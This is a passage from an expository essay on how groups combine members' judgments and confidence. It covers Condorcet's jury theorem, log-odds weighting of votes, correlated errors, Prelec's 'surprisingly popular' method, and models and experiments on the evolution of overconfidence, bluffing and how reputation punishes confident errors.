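Feedback quickly weakens this defence when one partner is much more accurate than the other. If the better partner is right in 70% of disagreements, then after only ten of them there is an 85% chance that she has been right more often than her partner, and less than a 5% chance that she has been right less often. Participants in the main equality-bias experiment completed 256 trials. Those who saw a running score didn't have to remember who had done better.

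Small differences in partners' accuracy take longer to detect, but ignoring them also does less harm. If the better partner is right in 55% of disagreements, tossing a coin instead of always following her lowers accuracy in those cases by only 5 percentage points. If she is right in 70%, it lowers accuracy by 20 points. Without feedback, though, partners can miss even a large difference.

Equal influence might also help people keep working together. Friedemann and colleagues cite the idea that groups seek balanced influence to stay cohesive. A partner whose opinion never counts may also stop making an effort. Over months of collaboration, these benefits could justify some loss of accuracy, but the equality-bias experiments lasted about two hours, too short to test this.

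## How should a group weigh judgments by confidence?

A majority vote gives everyone equal influence by design, and under the right conditions it works extremely well. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet studied how likely a jury is to reach the right verdict. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, restate his result, which scholars now call Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose a group must choose between two answers that are equally likely beforehand. It has an odd number of members, *N*, and each is right with the same probability, *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is

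*P* = Σ C(*N*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of *N*, and the sum runs over every *k* that makes a majority. If *p* is above ½, this chance rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. If *p* is below ½, it falls towards zero.

For example, if each member of a three-person jury is right 60% of the time, all three will be right in 21.6% of cases and exactly two in 43.2%, so the majority will be right in 64.8%. If the jury has seven such members, the majority will be right 71% of the time, and if it has 101, about 98%.

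The theorem depends heavily on independence, meaning that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Keeping the members apart doesn't guarantee independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, people who never influence one another still make the same mistakes if they rely on the same evidence or were taught the same way of thinking.

Counting votes equally also wastes information when some members know more than others, or when someone is surer than usual. A better rule weights each vote according to how likely it is to be right.

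### Weights from Bayes' rule

The best weights follow from Bayes' rule, which gives how much evidence should change the odds of a claim. Suppose the answers A and B are equally likely beforehand, and a voter who is right with probability *p* chooses A. She would choose A with probability *p* if A were correct, and with probability 1 − *p* if B were correct. Her vote therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by *p*/(1 − *p*). A vote for B would divide those odds by the same amount.

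If the votes are independent given the correct answer, the group can multiply all these factors together. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote gets the weight

*w* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

and the group should choose the answer with the larger total.

The economists Nitzan and Paroush published this rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). The mathematician Lloyd Shapley had proved it separately in 1979. In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984), Shapley and Grofman report that researchers working on pattern recognition and automata had used the same mathematics even earlier for other purposes.

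| Chance of being right | Odds | Weight (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 75% | 3 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

A vote at 90% confidence has odds of 9 to 1 of being right, and a vote at 75% has odds of 3 to 1. The odds of independent votes multiply, so two votes at 75% exactly balance one opposing vote at 90%. Three votes at 70% have combined odds of about 12.7 to 1, so they outweigh the vote at 90%. The odds that the three are right are then 12.7 to 9, a probability of about 59%.

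The weights rise steeply near certainty, so calibration matters most at the top of the scale. Someone who says "99%" but is right only 90% of the time gets more than twice the weight she deserves, and someone who says "100%" gets infinite weight.

Shapley and Grofman give the example of a group in which two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the better two alone. With the optimal weights, the group is right 92.7% of the time. The three weaker members together have less weight than one of the better members, so they only matter when the better two disagree. They then break the tie, and are right more often than a coin toss would be.

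A member's weight depends only on her own accuracy, so she should keep the same weight in every group, but her influence on the decision also depends on the other members' weights. In a group whose members are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the group should always follow the best member, because her weight is greater than the other two combined. If the weakest member improves to 65%, the optimal rule becomes a simple majority.

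In these examples, *p* is a track record. But a member may be surer about one question than another, and Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* shows that the same kind of rule applies when people report a degree of belief. So a group can use confidence-weighted voting, which replaces *p* with the confidence members state on each question. With two people, this gives the same answers as the maximum-confidence rule, but in larger groups several fairly sure members can outvote the most confident one.

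### What a calibrated number leaves out

In the models of pairs doing the contrast task, partners who exchanged only their confidence did worse than partners who shared the strength and noise of their evidence separately. Adding the partners' log-odds together can eliminate this gap, but only if everyone knows how strong the signal is.

Suppose the target always stands out by the same known amount, *d*, so the true contrast difference is either +*d* or −*d*. A partner with noise σ gets a reading of *x*. The height of the bell curve centred on +*d*, divided by the height of the one centred on −*d*, gives the odds that the target was in the second display. The logarithm of these odds simplifies to 2*dx*/σ². When two partners add their log-odds, they get

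2*d*(*x*₁/σ₁² + *x*₂/σ₂²)

The part in brackets is the same sum that partners use under direct signal sharing, so the pair does equally well. Each person's confidence already includes the weight of 1/σ².

This reverses the outcome of the earlier trial. In that trial, the better partner had a noise of 3 and a reading of +3, while the weaker partner had a noise of 10 and a reading of −12. If both know that the target always stands out by 3 points, the better partner should be 88% sure of the second display. The weaker partner should be only 67% sure of the first, knowing that such a large reading must be mostly noise. The pair rightly follows the better partner, with 78% confidence.

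If the difficulty varies from trial to trial, the weaker partner can't rule out that the target really was that obvious. If all contrast differences are equally likely beforehand, he is back to being 88% sure of the first display. His confidence then reflects only the ratio of his reading to his noise, and quite different evidence can produce the same ratio:

| Better partner | Other partner | What all the evidence supports |
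|---|---|---|
| Reading +3, noise 3: 84% sure of "second" | Reading −12, noise 10: 88% sure of "first" | "Second", 73% |
| Reading +3, noise 3: 84% sure of "second" | Reading −3.6, noise 3: 88% sure of "first" | "First", 56% |

Both pairs state the same confidence, perfectly calibrated in every case, yet the best answer differs between them. No rule that uses only stated confidence can get both cases right. Each pair also needs to know how noisy each partner's evidence is.

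Varying difficulty also violates the independence that the log-odds rule requires, because both partners get poor evidence from a faint target and good evidence from an obvious one. If two partners with equal noise are each 84% sure of the same answer, adding their log-odds gives 97%, but the evidence supports only 92%. Difficulty varied in the real contrast experiments, so even perfectly calibrated partners could not have relied on confidence alone.

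### Real groups of three

Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, examined whether people combine confidence in roughly this way, using a task that meets the rule's conditions. They tested 21 students in seven groups of three. Each student saw a rapid sequence of 11 to 13 red and blue disks and judged whether it came from a fair coin or one that came up red 60% of the time. The three members of a group saw different sequences from the same coin, so their evidence was independent, and they knew how biased the coin might be.

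Each student privately chose a coin and stated a confidence between 50% and 100%. The group then talked, usually for no more than two minutes, and agreed on an answer and a confidence. Groups were most likely to win money in a lottery if their stated confidence was accurate. An answer counted as correct if the three sequences together best supported it.

Over 12 trials per group, the real groups were right 76.2% of the time. Confidence-weighted voting, which the researchers applied to the private answers, was equally accurate, compared with 66.7% for a simple majority vote. The confidence levels calculated by weighted voting also correlated strongly with those the groups stated (*r* = 0.83).

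These figures come from only 84 group decisions, and the difference between 76.2% and 66.7% is eight decisions. The real groups' advantage over the majority vote is statistically significant in one test (*p* = 0.016) but not in another (*p* = 0.084). The researchers also designed half the trials so that one well-informed member should outweigh two who had seen ambiguous sequences. A majority vote would do better on an ordinary mix of problems, where such cases are less common.

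The groups seemed to depart from the rule by treating members more equally than they should have, so two unsure members overruled a confident one too easily. This fits the equality bias seen in pairs, but Meyen and colleagues found that a model without that bias explained the data about as well, once they took into account that it was simpler.

The groups' underconfidence is clearer. On average, they behaved as if they had multiplied the combined log-odds by 0.53. If members' ratings together implied 90% confidence, such a group would report about 76%. This reduction went beyond a sensible correction for overconfident members, because high group confidence was also lower than the disks justified. Underconfidence doesn't change which answer a group picks, but it could lead the group to pay for an unnecessary extra test.

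### When people make the same mistakes

Meyen and colleagues had to give each student a separate sequence because shared evidence is so common elsewhere. Radiologists who examine the same X-ray, for instance, will all tend to go wrong if the image is poor. A formula in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* shows how quickly this erodes the value of extra opinions. If *J* equally accurate experts estimate a quantity, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, they are worth only

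*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.3, ten experts are worth 2.7 independent ones, and even an unlimited number are worth no more than 3.3.

Copying can make votes just as fragile. Grofman and colleagues describe a large group whose members are each right 60% of the time but copy an opinion leader 20% of the time. When the leader is right, each of the others votes correctly with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, so the majority is almost certain to be right. When the leader is wrong, the probability is only 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the majority is almost certain to be wrong. The group is therefore right about 60% of the time, the same as its leader, whereas without copying the majority would almost always be right.

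Calibrated confidence doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. Meyen and colleagues imagine three people judging a criminal case. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows a different exonerating fact. If each fact doubles the odds in its direction, two facts for guilt and one for innocence make each person 67% sure of guilt. Adding their log-odds counts each incriminating fact three times and gives an 89% probability of guilt. But the full evidence contains three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones, so innocence is 67% likely.

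If the three people told each other what they knew, they could count each fact once, which no confidence scale would let them do. Talking makes people's opinions less independent, but it can also improve each opinion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that the overall effect is usually good.

When discussion isn't possible, Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting voters into blocs whose members tend to make the same mistakes. The group first finds the best rule for combining votes within each bloc, then weights the bloc according to how often that rule is right. Ten students of one teacher might then together count for only slightly more than one student.

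Shapley and Grofman also show that unanimous agreement can be a sign that a group is wrong. Suppose someone always manages to deceive exactly one of three voters, and the other two usually get the answer right. At least one voter is always wrong, so if all three agree, they are all wrong. This case is contrived, but it shows that nobody can tell how strongly a set of votes supports an answer without knowing how the voters' errors are related.

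Adding voters also can't make up for misleading evidence that they all share. If the shared evidence points to the right answer in 90% of cases, even a huge crowd that counts its votes carefully will be right only about 90% of the time.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Sometimes a minority is right but no more confident than the majority. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because it is a large, famous city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said no were about as confident as those who said yes, so weighting the votes by confidence did not help. Relying on confidence also failed for pairs on Koriat's misleading items.

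The researchers therefore also asked people to predict how others would answer. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority because they knew how tempting the wrong answer was. On average, people predicted more yes votes than there were, so no got more votes than predicted. Prelec and colleagues call such an answer "surprisingly popular", and their method is to choose it.

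They also prove that votes and confidence are sometimes not enough to identify the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. Their proof compares idealised versions of two questions, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). In each, all voters start with the same background knowledge, and then each gets one private clue.

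| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of yes from shared knowledge alone | 7 to 5 | 1 to 2 |
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence are identical for the two questions, so any rule that uses only these must give the same answer to both. A majority vote gives yes, which is wrong for Philadelphia. The log-odds rule gives no, because the two yes votes at 67% confidence have combined odds of 2 × 2 = 4, while the one no vote at 83% has odds of 5. That answer is wrong for Columbia. The predictions differ between the questions and identify the correct answer to both.

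The log-odds rule fails here, as in the criminal case, because each voter's confidence includes the shared knowledge, so the rule counts that knowledge once per voter. Someone who knew the shared odds could divide them out of each person's stated odds. For Philadelphia, two yes votes would then be worth about 2.0 and one no vote 7. For Columbia, two yes votes would be worth 16 and one no vote 2.5. Both answers would be right. An outsider who collects the votes usually doesn't know the shared odds, but people's predictions supply that information.

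Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the price of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 questions for which people also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote (*p* = 0.011). It also made 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference could be due to chance. Compared with majority voting, the method reduced errors by 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most people predicted a nearly even split.

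The method works only if some people know the answer and realise that others don't, so it fails when everyone shares the same misconception. Someone who wants an answer to win can also manipulate the result by understating how many votes they expect it to get. And the method requires people to judge what others think, in addition to any judgment they make about their own thinking. Knowing how sure each member is can therefore be less useful to a group than knowing what each member expects the others to think.

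### Art prices and skin lesions

Accurate background knowledge that experts have in common can make a group's error worse. In the art study, 20 professionals, mostly gallery managers, judged the price of 90 twentieth-century works. They knew that expensive works are rare, so each was reluctant to call an unfamiliar one expensive. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but the majority vote was right only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method largely removed this bias by accepting the higher price when about a quarter of the professionals voted for it.

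Doctors face a similar problem with rare diseases. Suppose 10% of a certain type of lesion are malignant, and two doctors with independent test results each conclude that a lesion has a 50% chance of being malignant. Each doctor's evidence has raised the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, a ninefold increase. Two such increases raise the odds to 9:1, so the lesion is 90% likely to be malignant. Adding the doctors' log-odds would instead give 50%, because it counts the base rate twice. Doctors who pool percentages therefore need to remove the base rate from each one and then count it once.

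Simple pooling can still improve diagnosis. *Making better decisions in groups* describes studies of skin and breast cancer in which the majority view of independent doctors was more accurate than the best single doctor. Using confidence can also help, though discussion may add to the benefit. Meyen and colleagues cite a study by Hautz and colleagues in which pairs of medical students who worked together made better diagnoses than those produced by adopting the more confident student's answer.

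Prelec and colleagues tested their method on 25 dermatologists with an average of 10.5 years of experience. Each judged 60 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, stated their confidence and estimated how other dermatologists' judgments would split. Biopsies had already established the right answers. The surprisingly popular diagnosis agreed with the biopsies better than the majority vote, the confidence-weighted vote or the answer with the highest average confidence. The study used only 80 images in all. A third or two-thirds of the images each doctor saw were malignant, so we can't tell from this study how well the method would work in a clinic where malignant lesions are much rarer.

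## Why would honest confidence survive if bluffing pays?

Any group that gives more weight to its most confident members also rewards people for sounding confident. Participants in the experiments on pairs had little to gain by exaggerating, but elsewhere a person who gets her way may win status or resources even if the group decides badly. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements a speaker can make without giving anything up. Listeners have much less reason to believe cheap talk from someone who gains by persuading them than from someone who shares their goals.

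Suppose half the people in a group know a subject well and are right 90% of the time, while the other half guess and are right 50% of the time. A listener's own opinion is right 75% of the time. As long as only the knowledgeable people say "I'm sure", she should adopt their answer when it differs from hers. If the guessers start saying it too, the people who say "I'm sure" are right only 70% of the time, and she does better to ignore it. Bluffing then no longer works, but the knowledgeable people can no longer show her that they know by saying "I'm sure".

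People may also exaggerate without lying. If people who sincerely overrate themselves do better than those who don't, selection will favour overconfidence, and even honest reports of confidence will mislead.

### A contest that rewards overconfidence

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2011) showed how a false belief about oneself could spread even if nobody else learns of it. In its model, two individuals want a resource worth *r*. Each has a capability, θᵢ or θⱼ, and the more capable one would win a fight. If only one claims the resource, she gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each incurs a cost *c*, and the winner takes the resource.

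| Her choice | Rival also claims | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| She claims and is stronger | *r* − *c* | *r* |
| She claims and is weaker | −*c* | *r* |
| She holds back | 0 | 0 |

If she knows that her rival will claim, and her chance of winning is *p*, fighting earns her *pr* − *c* on average, so she should fight whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*r*. If the resource is worth four times the cost of a fight, any chance above 25% is enough. Whenever *r* is more than 2*c*, the break-even chance is below one half, so some people who will probably lose should fight anyway. Claiming is even more attractive if the rival might back down.

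The individuals in the model don't make this calculation. Each sees her own capability as θᵢ + *k* and her rival's as θⱼ + ν, where ν is an error that is equally likely to be +ε or −ε. She claims the resource if she thinks she is stronger:

θᵢ + *k* > θⱼ + ν

The bias *k* is positive for overconfident individuals, negative for underconfident ones and zero for those who see themselves accurately. Because the rule includes neither *r* nor *c*, an unbiased individual passes up fights that would be worth the risk, and overconfidence compensates for this.

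For example, suppose that people always misjudge a rival by 2 points in one direction or the other, and that everyone overrates themselves by 2 points. Farah's rival looks 1 point stronger than she really is. Either he is actually 1 point weaker or he is 3 points stronger, and these are about equally likely if errors are small compared with the differences between people. If he is weaker, he will claim only when he has underrated her, which is half the time. If he is stronger, he will always claim. By claiming, Farah therefore gets *r* a quarter of the time, *r* − *c* a quarter of the time and −*c* half the time, for an average of

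*r*/2 − 3*c*/4

This is positive if *r* is more than 1.5 times *c*. An unbiased Farah would walk away, while a Farah who overrates herself by 2 points would claim. Any more overconfidence would only hurt her, because a rival who looked 3 points stronger would really be stronger whichever way she had misjudged him, and he would always fight.

When fights are very damaging, the same reasoning favours caution. If everyone in a population underrates themselves by ε, they claim only when they are certain to be stronger, so nobody ever fights. A bolder newcomer gains from claiming in doubtful cases only if *r* is more than a third of *c*.

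| Value of the resource divided by the cost of a fight | Stable populations |
|---|---|
| Above 3/2 | Everyone is overconfident by ε |
| Between 1/3 and 3/2 | A mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals, or an unbiased population if errors are small enough |
| Below 1/3 | Everyone is underconfident by ε, or, with moderate errors, a mixture of very underconfident and unbiased individuals |

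Johnson and Fowler also simulated errors that follow a bell curve. Overconfidence then does best whenever *r* is more than about 0.7 times *c*, and underconfidence does best below that. Accurate self-assessment is stable only exactly at the threshold. The threshold is about the same with three rivals, and it falls to 0.45 if fighting harms winners only a fifth as much as losers. Both biases grow as people become worse at judging their rivals.

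In the model, moderately overconfident individuals do better than those with unlimited overconfidence, who always fight, and those who never fight. Always fighting leads individuals into fights they are sure to lose, and never fighting means giving up resources that no one else would have claimed.

### Biased beliefs or a better rule?

False beliefs are useful in this model because the individuals follow a poor decision rule. Van Veelen and Nowak (2011) point out in *Evolution*, a commentary in the same issue of *Nature*, that perfect rationality could produce the same winning behaviour without overconfidence. Someone who understands the payoffs can correctly judge that her rival is probably a little stronger and claim the resource anyway.

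Johnson and Fowler acknowledge that the overconfident individuals in their model act as if they were calculating expected payoffs. They suggest that evolution may have favoured overconfidence because it is a simple rule that is quicker and demands less of the brain.

Other critics have raised similar doubts about error management theory, which holds that when one kind of error does more harm than another, selection favours a tendency to make the less harmful one. McKay and Efferson argue that biased behaviour requires biased beliefs only if something prevents people from forming accurate ones. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, distinguish biased beliefs, which can be optimal, from biased outcomes, which are not. They think that explanations based on winning conflicts or deceiving others are still incomplete, and that a better theory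 would have to explain how limits arose in the mechanisms behind decisions. Jefferson argues that error management theory also fits poorly with the evidence on overconfidence. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) still defend such biases as adaptations to the problems our ancestors faced.

People give flattering accounts of themselves. Van Veelen and Nowak cite surveys in which 70% of high-school students rated themselves above-average leaders and 94% of college professors rated themselves above-average teachers. But these surveys didn't involve contests, so they can't show that contests produced the bias.

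The objection matters a great deal for confidence sharing. Suppose the resource is worth four times the cost of a fight, *c*, and Farah has a 30% chance of winning. Fighting earns her 0.2*c* on average, so she can know her chance, fight anyway, and truthfully tell an ally that she will probably lose. If she fights because she overrates herself, she will tell the ally that she expects to win. She would win the same resources either way, but she would mislead her ally only if she were overconfident. Researchers can't tell the two cases apart by watching who fights, so they would have to measure beliefs privately, for example by paying people for accurate estimates of their chances.

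Even sincere overconfidence of this kind needn't make confidence reports useless. In the model, individuals add a fixed amount to their estimate of their own strength. Someone who always overrates herself by the same amount can still have good metacognitive sensitivity, and listeners who know her habits can correct for the bias. This is harder in a population that mixes overconfident and underconfident people, because listeners must first learn which kind each person is.

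### How confidence wins influence

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. This benefit of overconfidence is different from the one in Johnson and Fowler's model, where nobody tries to persuade anyone. Someone who believes her own exaggeration isn't hiding a lie, so she lacks a conscious bluffer's reason to seem nervous, which may give a bluffer away.

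An experiment by Schwardmann and van der Weele supports two parts of this idea: the prospect of persuading others can raise people's private confidence, and higher confidence can make them more persuasive. Some participants knew they could earn money by convincing others that they had performed better than their rivals. In private, these participants were significantly more confident about their performance than a control group. The researchers also gave people noisy feedback, which raised some participants' confidence by chance. Those participants were more persuasive face to face.

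Overconfidence can also bring lasting status. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) describes research by Anderson and colleagues (2012) in which overconfident people spoke first, dominated the conversation and showed little deference, and others tended to treat them as competent. In three later studies, Kennedy, Anderson and Moore showed group members objective information about how well everyone had done. Even then, the overconfident members didn't end up with lower status than people who had judged themselves accurately.

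If people gained status just by sounding sure, groups would lose accuracy as well. Fu, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2017), in *When Confidence and Competence Collide*, studied this with an online game that more than 5,800 people played. Each player explored street-level photographs of an unknown place for three minutes, marked a guess on a map and chose one of four confidence levels, from "Could be anywhere" to "I know the region!!!" Teammates then discussed their guesses in a chat room and agreed on one location.

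More than half of the players misjudged how precise their guess was. Confident players had more influence on the team's answer even when their guess was no better than their teammates'. They also introduced more ideas. When the player with the best guess was less confident than the player with the worst, the team generally did worse than teams with equally good guesses but accurate confidence.

The players on a team shared the same goal, so few of them had a reason to bluff. Most were probably just wrong about how good their answers were, and sharing a goal doesn't make people better at judging that.

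### What happens to people who are confidently wrong

Listeners can discourage exaggeration by remembering who was sure and wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested whether they do in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. According to The Psychologist, participants judged two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible.

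It is reasonable for listeners to lose more trust in a speaker after a confident error than after a tentative one. Suppose honest people who say "I'm sure" are wrong 10% of the time, while bluffers who say it are wrong 50% of the time. A single confident error then multiplies the odds that the speaker is a bluffer by five. An error by someone who said "I think so, but I may be wrong" is much weaker evidence of bluffing, because honest people who say that are often wrong.

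In a follow-up with two opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. Without other information, people assumed that a confident witness was likely to be right. Once they had evidence about how well a witness's confidence matched her accuracy, they relied on that instead.

In *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, Vullioud, Clément and colleagues argue that such reactions enforce a commitment. A speaker who sounds sure accepts that she will lose more trust if she is wrong, which gives listeners a reason to believe her. In their experiments, participants who received the same advice from a confident and an unconfident adviser usually followed the confident one. When the advice proved bad, they came to trust the unconfident adviser more.

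The same researchers also compared advisers whom people had chosen for their confidence with advisers chosen for their competence. After giving bad advice, those chosen for their confidence lost more trust. People therefore blame an adviser for having claimed to be sure as well as for being wrong.

Punishing every confident error would make people too cautious, since even someone who is right 95% of the time is sometimes wrong. Listeners seem to allow for this. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, describe a witness who confidently identifies the wrong passenger in a car because the passenger has an identical twin. They contrast him with a witness who identifies the right passenger but could not have seen her face. In their two experiments, strong evidence restored trust in a confident speaker who was wrong, while a confident speaker with weak evidence lost trust even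 though he was right. Listeners who know what evidence a speaker had can therefore catch a bluffer even when he happens to be right.

Tracking how well other people's confidence matches their accuracy is demanding. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports four experiments in which both adults and children aged five and six used confidence and accuracy to decide whom to believe. Only the adults lost trust in people whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Children can say "I don't know" before that age, so the ability to report uncertainty seems to develop earlier than the ability to discount other people's unreliable reports.

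### Words are easier to check than posture

The studies of witnesses and advisers found that overconfidence backfires, while Kennedy and colleagues found that it doesn't. Tenney and colleagues suspected that the results differed because of how people expressed their confidence. The witnesses had stated it in words, while people in groups mostly conveyed it through their voice and posture.

In one experiment, 444 participants had to choose a partner for a paid task, recognising emotions in photographs of faces. Half read what two candidates had said about their results in a practice round. The confident candidate said he had done better than the vast majority of people, and the cautious one said he had probably scored below average. The other half watched videos in which the candidates talked about their background, such as where they were from. The confident candidate stretched out over the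 neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one hunched forward and spoke softly. Participants rated both candidates from 1 to 6, learned that both had scored below average, and rated them again.

| Candidate | Rating before the results | Rating after the results |
|---|---|---|
| Confident in words | 4.39 | 2.80 |
| Cautious in words | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| Confident in posture and voice | 4.12 | 2.82 |
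| Cautious in posture and voice | 3.07 | 2.45 |

At first, 68% of participants who had read statements and 69% of those who had watched videos chose the confident candidate. After learning the results, 60% of the readers chose the cautious one, while 67% of the viewers still chose the confident one. Tenney and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with a different task, and similar results in a third with female candidates.

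In the ratings, both confident candidates lost a lot of support, and the one who had boasted in words lost only slightly more than the other (*p* = 0.054). The cautious candidates differed more. The one who had said he probably scored below average lost nothing when this turned out to be true, while the one who had only looked timid lost 0.62 points. Listeners gave credit for an accurate admission of weakness, and this was a large part of why modesty won.

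The videos also differed from the statements in content, because the man who stretched out over the chairs had made no claim about the task that he could be held to. Tenney and colleagues argue that confident behaviour so often escapes punishment because the person can plausibly deny having meant anything by it. In a later experiment, they clearly linked the confident behaviour to a claim that the results could disprove, and it then hurt the candidate's reputation too.

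This is an argument for the coordination hypothesis that the experiments with linked handles could not provide. A push or a loud voice may convey confidence as well as words do, but a statement such as "I'm 90% sure it was the second one" is easier to remember, repeat to others and check. Explicit reports may therefore be easier to keep honest. But someone who wants to exaggerate can avoid stating their confidence in words, and people in ordinary groups rarely state it outright.

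### When exaggeration stops paying

A simple calculation shows how much punishment honesty requires. Suppose that being believed is worth the same to a speaker every time, and that a listener who catches her in a confident error ignores her on the next *n* occasions. She is right with probability *p*, and her errors come to light with probability *d*. If she gains and risks nothing by sounding unsure, sounding sure pays only when

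*p* > 1 − 1/(*dn*)

Suppose a speaker loses five chances to be believed each time one of her errors comes to light. If every error does, she should say "I'm sure" only when she is more than 80% likely to be right, and listeners can then take the phrase to mean at least that. If only half of her errors come to light, the threshold falls to 60%. If she will never see the listener again, or nobody will ever know who was right, she should always claim to be sure.

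A fixed penalty for being wrong can separate "sure" from "unsure", but it can't make people report honestly whether they are 70% or 90% confident. That requires a penalty that rises with the confidence they express. Everyday reputation adjusts penalties much more crudely than the Brier score, under which people get their best expected score by stating exactly the probability they believe.

Shared payoffs also reduce the temptation to bluff. When the bold novice always overruled the modest expert, their joint accuracy fell from 85% to 60%. If both earn the same reward for each correct joint answer, his exaggeration reduces his earnings as much as hers. They disagree on 43% of the questions, so he benefits from exaggerating only if getting his way in a disagreement is worth more to him than about 58% of the reward for a correct answer.

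After cooperating, people often compete over the proceeds. In *Absolute versus relative success*, Soldà and colleagues (2021) manipulated how much each member of a pair thought they had contributed to a jointly earned prize, then had the pair negotiate over how to divide it. Confident negotiators earned more than their partners but received less money overall. Selection would therefore favour overconfidence if success depended on outdoing one's own partner, but would work against it if success depended on how much one brought home compared with everyone else in the population.

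Punishment may also work better on liars than on people who deceive themselves. Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016), in *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*, modelled populations in which bluffing and overconfidence could both evolve. Bluffing tended to reach a higher level than overconfidence, but it was less resistant to punishment. A liar can stop when the punishment outweighs the benefit of lying, but people who sincerely overrate themselves don't know they are doing it.

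### Overconfidence as an honest signal

*Talking the talk, not walking the walk* (Dawson and de Meza, 2026) offers a theory of why people believe sincere but inflated claims even though self-deception is common. In this theory, high self-belief leads people into bad decisions, but these mistakes harm able people less, and able people gain more from seeming able. The best level of self-belief is therefore higher for able people, so an observer can infer ability from confidence even though everyone overrates themselves.

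The University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident* compares overconfidence to a peacock's tail, which only healthy birds can carry. Listeners discount what people claim about themselves, so someone who judged herself accurately would seem worse than she is. The theory also offers a reason why people fear losses more than they value gains. This fear limits the damage from overconfidence and usually stays hidden, so it doesn't spoil the impression that confidence makes.

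The signal depends on confident people actually taking risks. If hidden caution removed all the risk of high self-belief, everyone could safely have it and it would not be informative. Dawson and de Meza argue that caution removes only part of the risk. Someone who could sound confident without believing it would also avoid the risk, so the theory works best if self-belief is hard to fake.

The model explains only how confidence could honestly reveal who is generally able, which helps a group choose a leader or a partner. But Dina and Emil need to know which of them saw the target on a particular trial. An able person with uniformly high self-belief would sound sure every time, even when she saw nothing, so her confidence could reflect her general ability but be a poor guide to whether any one answer is right.

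### The conditions that sharing confidence needs

Partners in the contrast task shared a goal, worked together for many trials and made specific claims. In most of the experiments, they also got computer feedback after each trial on who had been right. These conditions are nearly ideal for honesty, so the gains in those experiments can't show that confidence would stay informative among rivals or strangers.

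If explicit metacognition evolved because it helped people coordinate, our ancestors must often have shared confidence in conditions that discouraged exaggeration. They needed a large enough stake in the joint result, or enough future dealings with the same people, to be worse off if they exaggerated. Others also had to find out when they were wrong, and their claims had to be definite enough to remember. Two hunters who share their catch meet these conditions when one says he is sure the rabbit went behind a rock. They soon find out whether he was right, and both go hungry if he was wrong. The same man meets few of these conditions when he says he would make a good chief. If he gets the position, he keeps the benefits, and nobody learns how a rival would have done.

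These conditions need not hold everywhere. People could be honest with partners and exaggerate to rivals if they kept an accurate private estimate and adjusted only what they said. An experiment could test this by having the same people report their confidence to a partner who shares their reward, to a rival and to an audience they are paid to persuade. It would also measure their private confidence each time, for example by offering them a second look at the evidence. If only the reports changed, people would still have the self-knowledge they need for coordination, even when competing. Schwardmann and van der Weele's result suggests that private confidence would sometimes change too. People who expect to persuade an audience may then still be overconfident when they report to a partner who relies on their estimate.

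## Did explicit metacognition evolve for coordination, through genes or through culture?

Hunters who share their catch have good reason to be honest about how sure they are. But this doesn't show that explicit metacognition arose because it helped people like them, or how it passed from one generation to the next. Children might inherit it genetically, like colour vision, or learn it from other people, like reading. In 2014, Shea and colleagues left open how much genes and culture each contributed, but they made four predictions about what explicit metacognition is for.

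### Four predictions

Three of the predictions are about new tasks that people do together. The tasks have to be new because practice can make a joint task automatic, and automatic processes don't need explicit metacognition.

- Preventing people from talking about how reliable their judgments are should harm their joint performance in a way that preventing them from talking about the task itself does not.
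- Mental load should harm joint performance by making the confidence people share less accurate or less detailed.
- People with higher general intelligence should do better at these joint tasks.
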